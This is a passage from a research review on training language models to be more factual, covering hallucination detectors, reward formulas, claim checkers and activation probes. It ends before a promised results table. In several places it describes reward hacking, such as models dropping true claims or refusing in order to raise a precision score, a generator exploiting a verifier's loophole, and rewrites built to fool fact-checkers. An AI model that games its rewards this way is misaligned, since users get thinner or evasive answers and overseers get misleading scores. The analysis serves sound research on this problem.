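Yang and colleagues describe their method as needing no external supervision. This is true of the reasoning, which nobody wrote for the model, but the detector starts from human labels and the checks on the generator use HotpotQA's stored answers. The method improves a detector, but Yang and colleagues did not use that detector to train a model that answers questions, so the results don't show whether such a model would state fewer falsehoods. The training also produces a generator that is better at writing hallucinations, which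 they warn against deploying.

### Static and evolving generators

Earlier methods for training detectors used a fixed generator. Yang and colleagues argue that its errors soon become too easy, and they tested this with Qwen3-4B on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 faithfulness tests. In a control experiment, the generator stayed frozen as the original base model while the detector received the same amount of training:

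| Generator | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Frozen | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

In the first round, the frozen generator was almost as useful as the evolving one. In the second, it seriously harmed the detector, whose score fell on all 11 tests. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from evolving the generator, not from extra training.

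Mislabelled examples could explain why the detector's score fell, since easy examples alone should only make it level off. Once the detector recognises nearly all of the frozen generator's real hallucinations, much of the remaining training signal may come from faithful answers wrongly labelled as hallucinations, which would teach it to flag faithful text. The detector may instead have learned to recognise the frozen generator's style. Yang and colleagues tested neither explanation, and they report no repeat runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

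*RADAR* (2026) applies a similar loop to fake news. Its generator alters the facts in news articles, using real articles as a guide to style, and its detector trains on the results over several rounds. The detector generally improved from round to round, and it also did better on fake news from a generator it had not trained against. This is some evidence that what a detector learns from an evolving generator is not limited to that generator's patterns.

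A detector can also learn something useful from a fixed set of artificial errors. *HalluPeer* (2026) used Qwen3-32B to insert hallucinations into reviews of scientific papers, and detectors trained on these did almost as well on errors inserted by Mistral or Llama models. In 1,161 real reviews, one detector caught all 20 genuine hallucinations but also flagged 22.1% of the cases without one. If each case is one review, that is about 250 false alarms.

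Artificial errors may still differ from the ones models make naturally. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, warns that good results on artificial errors do not necessarily carry over to natural ones, because the procedure that creates the errors can leave traces. These traces may be similar across language models. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options written by several models resembled one another and differed from those written by people. A detector that does well on errors from an unfamiliar model may therefore have learned a style that many models share.

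The share of hallucinations in the training data also matters. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that a detector trained on RAGTruth, where hallucinations are relatively rare, flagged too few hallucinations in other data. A detector trained on a set where 96% of the examples contained a hallucination flagged too many. Hallucination Self-Play trains on a balanced mixture, and its detector gained recall while losing a little precision. Some of its improvement may come simply from flagging more text as hallucinated.

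### False claims that stop being false

Hallucination Self-Play uses stored answers to check the generator's output. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a test measures only whether a false claim fools the verifier. They asked GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B to rewrite 400 false claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that supplies evidence for each claim, so that a verifier would no longer reject them. Each rewritten claim was supposed to make the same false statement as the original.

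One of the claims was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, but the evidence dates it to 2007. GPT-4.1's version kept the 2010 date and cited "insider reports" to support it. The verifier stopped rejecting the claim, although it was still false in the same way. Mistral-7B's version changed the year to 2007 and added that some insiders dated the filming to 2005. This also got past the verifier, but it no longer contained the original error.

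To separate these cases, AtomEval breaks each claim into small statements with a subject, a relation, an object and any details on which its truth depends, such as a date or a negation. A rewrite is valid only if every original statement still follows from it. Cen and colleagues tested five ways of rewriting, with two verifiers fine-tuned on FEVER. These are some of the results, as shares of the claims that the verifier had originally rejected:

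| Rewriting method | Generator | Verifier | Fooled the verifier | Fooled it and was valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out details | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.40% | 0.27% |
| Leaving out details | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.07% | 2.13% |
| Making the claim more complex | Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.03% | 15.11% |
| Making the claim more complex | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10% | 51.66% |

In the first row, 294 of 375 rewrites fooled the verifier and only one was valid. The others were often invalid because they omitted the detail that made the claim false. Without its date, the claim about *Reign Over Me* is only that it is an American film, which is true, so a verifier is right to stop rejecting it. Counting invalid rewrites as successes can also reverse a comparison, as the last two rows show. Mistral-7B seems much better than GPT-4.1 at fooling the BERT verifier, but GPT-4.1 produced more than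 three times as many valid rewrites.

Filtering for fluency or for similarity to the original claim doesn't solve the problem. In the second row, a similarity filter lowered the success rate only from 41.07% to 40.27%. Changing one year in a sentence leaves the rest intact, so it barely lowers the overall similarity score.

Cen and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to repair 40 invalid rewrites that had fooled a verifier. After the repair, all 40 passed the validity check, but only nine still fooled the verifier, so most of the invalid rewrites had fooled it because they no longer contained the falsehood.

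These figures probably understate how many of the rewrites would be useful for training a detector. AtomEval accepts only rewrites that keep the original falsehood, but a detector can also learn from a new one, such as the unsupported date of 2005. But AtomEval is also somewhat lenient. In a comparison with human judgements of 400 rewrites, about 19% of those it accepted were invalid. The two generators also had only one attempt at each claim and no feedback from the verifier. A generator trained against a verifier would have a much stronger incentive to find this loophole, as Yang and colleagues saw when they removed their checks.

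### How often wrong options are wrong

Test designers have a similar problem with distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. A language model that writes distractors is usually given the correct answer, which should make it easy to write something else. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to write distractors and had people rate how clearly incorrect they were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 5.00 for mathematics, 4.81 for reading comprehension and 3.76 for commonsense reasoning.

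A commonsense question can have several good answers, whereas in mathematics any number other than the solution is wrong. For a question about a plausible effect of a student forgetting her assignment, the stored answer was "She made up an excuse", but the model's distractors included "She did not turn in her homework" and "She got in trouble", which are at least as good. The model also had trouble when the correct answer was "all of these", because the other options then have to be true and it had been trained to write false ones.

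Byun and Choi then replaced the original distractors in MMLU with new ones and tested 21 models on both versions. The models' ranking hardly changed, and their accuracy fell by about 5 points on average. They take this as a sign that the new version is slightly harder. But accuracy would also fall if some of the new distractors were correct, so the test can't distinguish convincing false answers from correct ones.

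GPT-4o proved unreliable when used in place of human raters. It was told to give higher scores to clearly incorrect distractors, but in 32 of 700 cases it gave a low score because the distractor was incorrect. A generator trained on such ratings would have some incentive to write true answers.

People also find it hard to decide whether a distractor is wrong enough. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) used a language model to write questions about UK government health guidance, and two experts checked 150 of them for faults such as a second equally correct option. They agreed on 81%, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.39. In an early version of the project, 44% of sampled questions were invalid. Better prompts and a newer model helped a great deal, and an automatic check flagged only about 8% of the questions from the final version. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test covering 285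 graduate disciplines, also uses models to write distractors, but an annotator checks each one before it becomes an option.

Even a valid distractor may not be convincing. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that language models can write mathematically valid distractors but often fail to anticipate the mistakes students really make. In *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) addressed this using an online learning platform's records of how often students picked each wrong option. They trained one model to predict which of two distractors more students would choose, then used its predictions as preferences in DPO to train a generator.

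Fifteen university students then answered 40 computer science questions that included distractors from four models. They picked the trained generator's distractors 86 times, GPT-4o's 45 times and the older GPT-3.5's 82 times, so a more capable model does not necessarily write more convincing errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their generator sometimes writes invalid distractors and that a person or a stronger model needs to review them. Their records show which wrong answers tempt students, but a detector needs examples of the wrong answers that language models produce, which may be different.

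### When false answers are easy to write

One might object that convincing false answers are much easier to produce than correct ones. Most factual questions have one correct answer and many wrong ones, and a model can produce a wrong one even when it can't produce the right one. This doesn't require a special generator, since the model's second- and third-ranked answers are usually plausible.

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) collect a model's most probable alternative answers to a question and prompt it separately for its confidence in each one. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and also 60% confidence in 1990. Since at most one year can be right, they divide the model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence across the answers, which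 here gives 0.6/1.2, or 50%. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total was higher on average when its answer was wrong, so its alternatives tend to be most convincing on the questions where it has the least knowledge.

Some of these alternatives may mean the same thing, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin use another model to check that each one contradicts the original answer. If ten answers all contradict one another, at least nine are false. A developer could therefore label all ten as false without an answer key and be right at least 90% of the time. That is as good as the result from Yang and colleagues, who found that nine out of ten of their generated answers were genuine hallucinations with all their checks in place. The labels become less reliable if the developer keeps only the answers that a detector accepts, because a true answer among the ten is the most likely to remain.

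In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that correct answers are the harder part. They asked models to answer questions as if writing in a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930, and compared the answers with real texts from the period. They then showed each model one of its own poor answers next to a real one. Reasoning models chose the real one 71% to 84% of the time, so they could often recognise a good answer that they had failed to produce. This also means that most of their failures would not have been convincing distractors. But the test is easier than a detector's usual task because the model sees both answers side by side. Many of the questions also depend on style and point of view as well as facts.

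The objection holds best for questions with short, mutually exclusive answers, such as dates, numbers and names, when a stored answer or a document can rule out the true one. Changing 1919 to 1905, for example, takes no skill. The objection is much weaker for open questions, where several answers may be right, and for any question on which a detector has already learned to catch the obvious errors. In AtomEval, nine of the 40 repaired rewrites were valid successes, which suggests that it can be hard to keep a claim false and still fool a verifier.

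Prompting a model for a false answer without giving it a document can fail when the model has learned a misconception about the question, even if the answer is a single word. Suppose the model has learned that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If a prompt asks it for a false answer about this, it will probably write that knuckle-cracking is harmless, which is true, and a detector that trains on this example learns to reject the true answer.

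## Judges and claim checkers in place of answer keys

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the stored one, so it misses correct paraphrases, much as the string search in Hallucination Self-Play does. If the key for the US president in 1950 is "Truman", exact match rejects "Harry S. Truman". Token F1 gives that answer partial credit, but it can't distinguish a correct answer from a denial of it. "Harry S. Truman" and "Eisenhower, not Truman" both score 0.5 because each has three words, one of which is in the key.

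A faulty key does more damage. A key written before July 2026 would still list Keir Starmer as the British prime minister. If the model answers Andy Burnham in seven of eight samples and Starmer in the other, GRPO gives the outdated answer an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one −0.38. Matching does not work for long answers even with a perfect key, because a good reply to "Tell me about William Crookes" could include any of hundreds of facts in any order.

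### What the evaluator compares the answer with

A learned evaluator assesses meaning, so it can recognise a paraphrase. Its accuracy depends largely on the information available to check the answer against.

A reference-based evaluator checks whether the model's answer agrees with a reference answer assumed to be correct. If the reference answer is that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, the evaluator can accept "There's no good evidence for that". It still needs an answer key, though, and repeats any mistakes in that key.

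An evidence-based evaluator searches for relevant passages and checks whether they support the answer, so it can score questions that have no stored answer. But it approves a false claim if the source is wrong, and it rejects a true one if the search misses the right passage.

A reference-free judge, such as the one in Greenblatt's loop, can evaluate answers to any question but relies only on its own knowledge, so the policy may share its errors or learn to exploit them. A probe, which reads the model's internal activations, also works without a reference.

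### GPT-judge and its successors

GPT-judge was an early learned evaluator of truthfulness. Lin and colleagues wanted a cheaper alternative to having people read every answer to TruthfulQA, so they fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on triples of a question, an answer and a true-or-false label. About 6,900 of the answers were the benchmark's reference answers, and about 15,500 were language model outputs that human evaluators had labeled.

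GPT-judge's verdicts matched people's on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training. They also matched on 89.5% of the human participant's answers, but 94% of those answers were true, so labeling every answer true would have produced more matches.

These tests used answers from models that were held out of GPT-judge's training data, but GPT-judge had already trained on labelled answers to the same questions. It could therefore do well by remembering which claims were false. This makes its agreement with people weak evidence that it could judge answers to new questions, which a training reward usually has to do.

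In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) still used this kind of judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3, to score TruthfulQA answers, though they used GPT-4 for another benchmark. The training schemes below mostly prompt a general-purpose model to check an answer against documents or search results. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) points out that using a large model to compute rewards for very many answers is impractical, so small specialised verifiers are another option.

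### Scoring a paragraph claim by claim

Suppose a model writes: "William Crookes was an English chemist. He discovered thallium. He died in 1905 and kept bees." A claim-level reward scores this in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that a checker can assess separately. Here there are four: that Crookes was an English chemist, discovered thallium, died in 1905 and kept bees.
2. A search engine retrieves passages about each claim.
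3. A verifier compares each claim with its passages. It labels the first two claims supported. The passages give 1919 as the year of his death, so the third is unsupported. If no passage mentions bees, the fourth is unsupported too, although it could be true.
4. A formula combines the labels into a reward.

FActScore, from 2023, splits a text into individual claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. VeriScore, from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against Google Search results.

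The simplest formula is precision, the number of supported claims $F$ divided by the total number of claims $T$. The paragraph's precision is 2/4, or 50%. Here is what happens as the model says less:

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | $F/(T+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 2 | 4 | 50% | 0.40 |
| First two sentences | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.67 |
| First sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
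| No claims | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Dropping the last sentence removes an error, as intended. Dropping the second removes a true and important fact at no cost to precision.

More generally, if the verifier would support an extra claim with probability $p$, adding the claim raises expected precision only if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{F}{T}$$

A model whose answer is already 90% precise therefore loses reward, on average, by adding a claim that is 80% likely to be right. As its answers become more precise, it has reason to omit more true claims. The last column adds one to the denominator, which avoids division by zero and slightly favours longer answers.

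### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing a long factual answer. Existing reasoning models did badly at writing such answers. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision on six tests, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training.

Their reward has three terms:

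$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, w$$

The first is the adjusted precision from the table. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns for each extra supported claim. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over a reference model's, and 0 otherwise.

The third term is there because a detailed, accurate answer can still fail to address the question. When asked in an early run who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney, offered information on immigration law instead, and listed many correct facts about it.

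Chen and colleagues wrote about 7,000 training questions with Llama 4. They first fine-tuned the model on its most precise answers to 3,000 of them, then used GRPO on the rest. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, but they ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds. These are the averages over the six tests, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the original model's:

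| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

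Rewarding precision alone did not make these answers less detailed than the original model's. The adjusted denominator may have helped by favoring answers with more claims, since an answer with no errors scores 0.83 with five claims and 0.97 with thirty. But the model raised its score with facts less relevant to the question, and the detail reward made this worse. The relevance term reversed the decline in quality with little loss of precision.

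The main model therefore uses only precision and relevance. It makes about half as many unsupported claims as the original and 23% more supported ones. A version trained with DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

No person checked these claims. Chen and colleagues used different models for the training and test versions of VeriScore, which makes it less likely that the policy merely learned one verifier's quirks. But both versions extract claims and search the web in the same way, so a flaw in that method could raise both scores.

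### Requiring every claim to be supported

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of reward. For short questions, an exact match earns 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. For long answers, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B checks each claim against a document. The answer earns 1 if the document supports every claim and 0 otherwise.

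This all-or-nothing reward strongly favors short answers. If each claim is independently 95% likely to pass, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of earning the reward, and one with five has a 77% chance. Wang and colleagues subtract up to 0.2 for low information density, but that is less than the 0.41 in expected reward that the model gains here by cutting 15 claims.

They trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Multiplying Qwen's average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of supported claims per answer:

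| Test | Answers with no unsupported claim | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (document supplied) | 47.1% → 79.4% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FActScore (biographies from memory) | 5.0% → 44.2% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (other topics from memory) | 38.0% → 73.0% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

Unsupported claims fell by about 80% or more on every test, but on two of the three the model also made far fewer supported claims. The FActScore result in the second column overstates the improvement, because a refusal counts as having no unsupported claims and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions. MiMo's answers also became shorter on all three tests.

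Two other methods for making answers more informative did not work well. One rewarded the model when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims, perhaps because the judge rated short, accurate answers above long ones full of errors. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

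On short questions from TriviaQA, Qwen's error rate fell from 65.9% to 28.9% while its accuracy rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, so most of the eliminated errors became refusals. This caution may depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half the training prompts. When they left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

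### Checking the reasoning as well

Wang and colleagues also applied the claim checker to the model's full reasoning. This improved results on FACTS Grounding but worsened them on LongFact. The checker may have treated tentative ideas as false claims even though the model later corrected them. Having the model summarise its reasoning and checking only the summary gave more balanced results.

Li and Ng avoid some of this problem by treating tentative remarks as neutral. An evaluator compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence and gives it +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer matches the key. If the final answer is correct and two of the four reasoning sentences are supported, one is neutral and one is contradicted, the reward is 1.25.

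Li and Ng also adjust the GRPO update sentence by sentence, making contradicted sentences less probable even in high-scoring answers and supported sentences more probable even in low-scoring ones. They report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models. But a wrong answer with fully supported reasoning earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer with entirely neutral reasoning.

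### KLCF: a checklist of what the model knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLCF, which discourages thin answers by rewarding the model for including facts it already knows. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims in those answers against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant items, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a truthfulness model, which learns to score claims without looking anything up.

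During reinforcement learning, an evaluator marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If $c$, $d$ and $m$ are the numbers of items in these three groups and $t$ is the average truthfulness score of the answer's claims, the main part of the reward is

$$R = \tfrac14 \cdot \frac{c}{c+d+m} + \tfrac14 \cdot \frac{c}{c+d} + \tfrac12\, t$$

Suppose the checklist for Crookes says that he was an English chemist, that he discovered thallium, and that he died in 1919. If the truthfulness model gives true claims 1 and false ones 0, and the claim about bees is false, the paragraph above scores 0.58. Its first sentence alone scores 0.83, and its first two sentences together score 0.92. An answer with all three facts scores 1. Unlike precision, this reward gives the model a reason to add the thallium claim and the correct date.

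Li and colleagues varied the weights when training Qwen2.5-14B. Recall in this table is the number of supported claims in an answer relative to a target of 32. The win rate is against the base model on LongFact.

| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
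| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Using the truthfulness model alone as the reward produced the most precise but least detailed answers. Adding the checklist restored the detail and kept more than half of the FActScore gain. On LongFact, the combined reward raised recall from 0.614 to 0.776.

The comparison with a base model may overstate how much precision improves in practice. KLCF training raised the FActScore of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the version already tuned to follow instructions, from 61.1% to 65.0% and its LongFact recall from 0.412 to 0.686. For a model that already gives fairly precise answers, the main benefit is therefore more detail.

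KLCF also makes training faster because it runs no searches while the model trains. Computing its reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore, though KLCF first needed 20 hours of preparation. However, its checklist contains only facts that the base model stated at least once in eight attempts. If the base model repeats a misconception every time, the true answer never gets onto the list. The truthfulness model might still classify the misconception as false, since its training labels came from Wikipedia, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the base model's knowledge could reinforce that model's mistakes.

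### Rubrics for what an answer should include

A rubric lists the information that a good answer to a particular question should contain, whether or not the model already knows it. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric for every training question. GPT-OSS-120B then merged each pair into one list of required and optional points.

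The coverage score $C$ is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes. If the answer includes all of them, optional points can add at most another 0.2. If a question has five required points and four optional ones, an answer with four of the required points scores 0.64, regardless of how many optional points it includes. An answer with all five required points and two optional ones scores 0.9.

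The combined reward is

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,w$$

where $G$ is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. An empty but harmless answer can therefore earn at most 0.6. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B on four tests, two of which supply documents:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
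|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding ($G$) only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

The third row shows results for a reward adapted from Chen and colleagues. It produced longer answers than rewarding grounding alone, but they still covered fewer of the important points than the original model's answers. With the rubric, coverage rose above the original model's level, but grounding improved much less.

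The binary grounding score may be part of the reason. One unsupported sentence in an answer sets $G$ to 0, and additional ones don't lower it further. A model that is likely to make at least one mistake can then gain by covering more points, even if it makes several more mistakes.

The same trade-off appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Rewarding grounding alone raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 51.2% but lowered coverage from 0.364 to 0.163. The combined reward raised both from their original values, to 38.2% and 0.461. In early runs that rewarded grounding alone, this model's answers quickly became so short that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers.

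Much of Qwen's improvement was in faithfulness. With the combined reward, the share of fully supported answers rose from about 44% to 58% on FACTS Grounding, but only from 17% to 22% on LongFact. On FActScore without documents, the share fell from about 10% to zero. Every trained version did similarly badly on that test, and even the one rewarded only for coverage lost most of its coverage, so the original model's result may not be comparable with theirs.

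Half of the training questions came without documents. For these, the rubric depends on the internal knowledge of GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and the judge can fall back on its own. An error these models share could therefore become a required point in the rubric.

### How accurate the checkers are

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators checked 300 claims that VeriScore had labelled. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. The other 35% were claims that VeriScore had rejected even though they had support.

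This kind of error can make the benefit of training look larger than it is. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. If those confirmation rates held before and after training, the corrected figures would be about 63% and 77%, a gain of 14 points instead of 23. This is a rough estimate because the error rates may differ between models. If the verdicts were used as a training signal, false rejections would also discourage the model from making true claims for which evidence is hard to find.

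Many of the mistakes claim checkers make come from retrieval. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that language models checked claims 14 to 22 percentage points more accurately with the correct evidence than with evidence they had retrieved. On one set of climate claims, they were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with none.

Checkers can also be weakest on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six models they tested were less accurate when checking claims that directly answered the question than when checking supplementary ones. Precision gives every claim equal weight, so a model could earn a high reward for a false answer surrounded by accurate background.

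These accuracy figures all depend on human labels, which may be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* found that ambiguous and mistaken labels can change the ranking of fact-checkers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how often experts mislabel claims. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long, AI-written research reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and most of these test claims contained a deliberate error.

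The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Four in five of those claims were unsupported, so rejecting every claim would have scored 80%. The experts evidently missed many of the errors, though they had no way of knowing what proportion of the claims were unsupported.

Huang and colleagues then had the experts review an AI checker's verdicts and evidence. In the first review, the experts' accuracy rose from 60.8% on their own to 80.4%, above the checker's roughly 73%. They accepted most of its valid corrections and usually resisted its mistakes. After two more reviews with stronger checkers, they reached 90.9%. People may therefore be much better at settling a disagreement over evidence than at finding the evidence.

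The resulting labels became a benchmark, DeepFact-Bench. These are some of the results with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model:

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

VeriScore and SAFE rely on short search excerpts, which often aren't enough to confirm a technical claim. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report, retrieves documents and generates follow-up questions about their details. It had an advantage in this comparison because the experts had revised the labels after seeing verdicts from versions of the same checker.

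The checker also did well on benchmarks it had not helped to create. Its accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was 84.6%, and rose to an estimated 94.7% after a review of its disagreements with the labels. That estimate may be too high, because the review could not reveal cases where the checker and the label were both wrong.

Careful checking is expensive. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs about $1.16 per claim. Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 questions with four answers each, and their final model made about 40 claims per answer. Checking every claim at that price would cost roughly $740,000. Checking ten related claims together lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but the accuracy of that version is 76.3%.

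## Rewards read from a model's internal activations

Searching for evidence on every claim is expensive, and a model that judges its own answers in words may repeat its own errors. A probe is a cheaper evaluator that uses information the model has already computed. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

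$$q = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds a weight for each of them, $b$ is a constant, and $q$ is the estimated probability that a claim is false. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and $b = -1$, the sum would be 1.5 and $q$ would be 0.82. To train the probe, a developer takes claims already labelled true or false and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $q$ is high for the false ones and low for the true ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

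### Why activations may signal a doubtful claim

A model can write a wrong date, such as "William Crookes died in 1905", as fluently as a correct one, but its activations may differ in the two cases. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which also uses internal signals as a training reward, summarises the earlier evidence. Researchers have used activations to extract knowledge without labels and to detect hallucinations, and have made answers more truthful by shifting some activations as the model wrote.

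A model can state a claim that its own activations mark as doubtful. *Features as Rewards*, a summary by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, suggests three reasons. The model may not be sure that the task calls for facts, since people also ask it to write fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded confident answers because checking them was too hard. The part of the network that checks a fact may also have little influence on the part that writes the answer.

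Rewards read from activations can be unreliable. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes performed close to chance on data unlike their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and attributed much of the difference between them to their training data, because a probe can learn a concept that merely accompanies falsehood in its examples. A probe may also miss a misconception that the model has learned firmly, since the model may represent it much like a fact.

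### Training probes on a fact-checker's verdicts

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). They prepared the probes in five steps:

1. Gemma answered about 21,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history, four times each. An instruction asked for detailed answers, so each contained about 65 checkable claims.
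2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, extracted the claims and checked each one twice with web search. If the two verdicts differed, the claim counted as undecided. Of about 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% unsupported and 12% undecided.
3. One probe learned to locate claims in Gemma's text, and a second learned to predict which ones Gemini would call unsupported.
4. Gemma received each unsupported claim again, with a note that a grader had flagged it, and chose whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemini then graded the retractions and corrections.
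5. Two more probes learned to predict those grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.

If the flagged claim is that Crookes died in 1905, a retraction might be "I'm not sure when he died", and a correction would give 1919. The untrained Gemma maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the error without adding another. Its retractions were more reliable, with 69% withdrawing the right claim.

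The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out claims. In the full system, where it depended on the first probe to locate the claims, it caught 56% of the unsupported ones, and 85% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. All these figures are measured against Gemini's verdicts, and the probes also learn Gemini's mistakes.

### Rewarding corrections and retractions

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the first two probes flag doubtful claims, and the policy generates 32 replies to each flagged claim. If $c$ is the correction probe's estimate that a correction is good, and $t$ the retraction probe's estimate for a retraction, the rewards are essentially

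$$R_{\text{correct}} = c, \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,(t - \lambda)$$

with $c$ and $t - \lambda$ kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the factor of 0.65 makes it less rewarding. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the replies.

With $\lambda = 0$, the best possible retraction scores about 0.62, so a correction is better only if it scores higher. This favors correcting a claim when the policy can supply the right fact and retracting it otherwise. A frozen copy of Gemma also reads each reply. Unreadable replies get −0.2 and vague ones get 0, so the policy can't gain reward with a general apology.

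### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts. That figure combines the effect of training with the effect of running the probes while the model writes. For each flagged claim, the policy generated 32 replies. The system took the most common choice among them (correct, retract or maintain), used the reward probes to pick the best reply of that kind, and inserted it into the answer before the policy continued. These are the averages over three runs:

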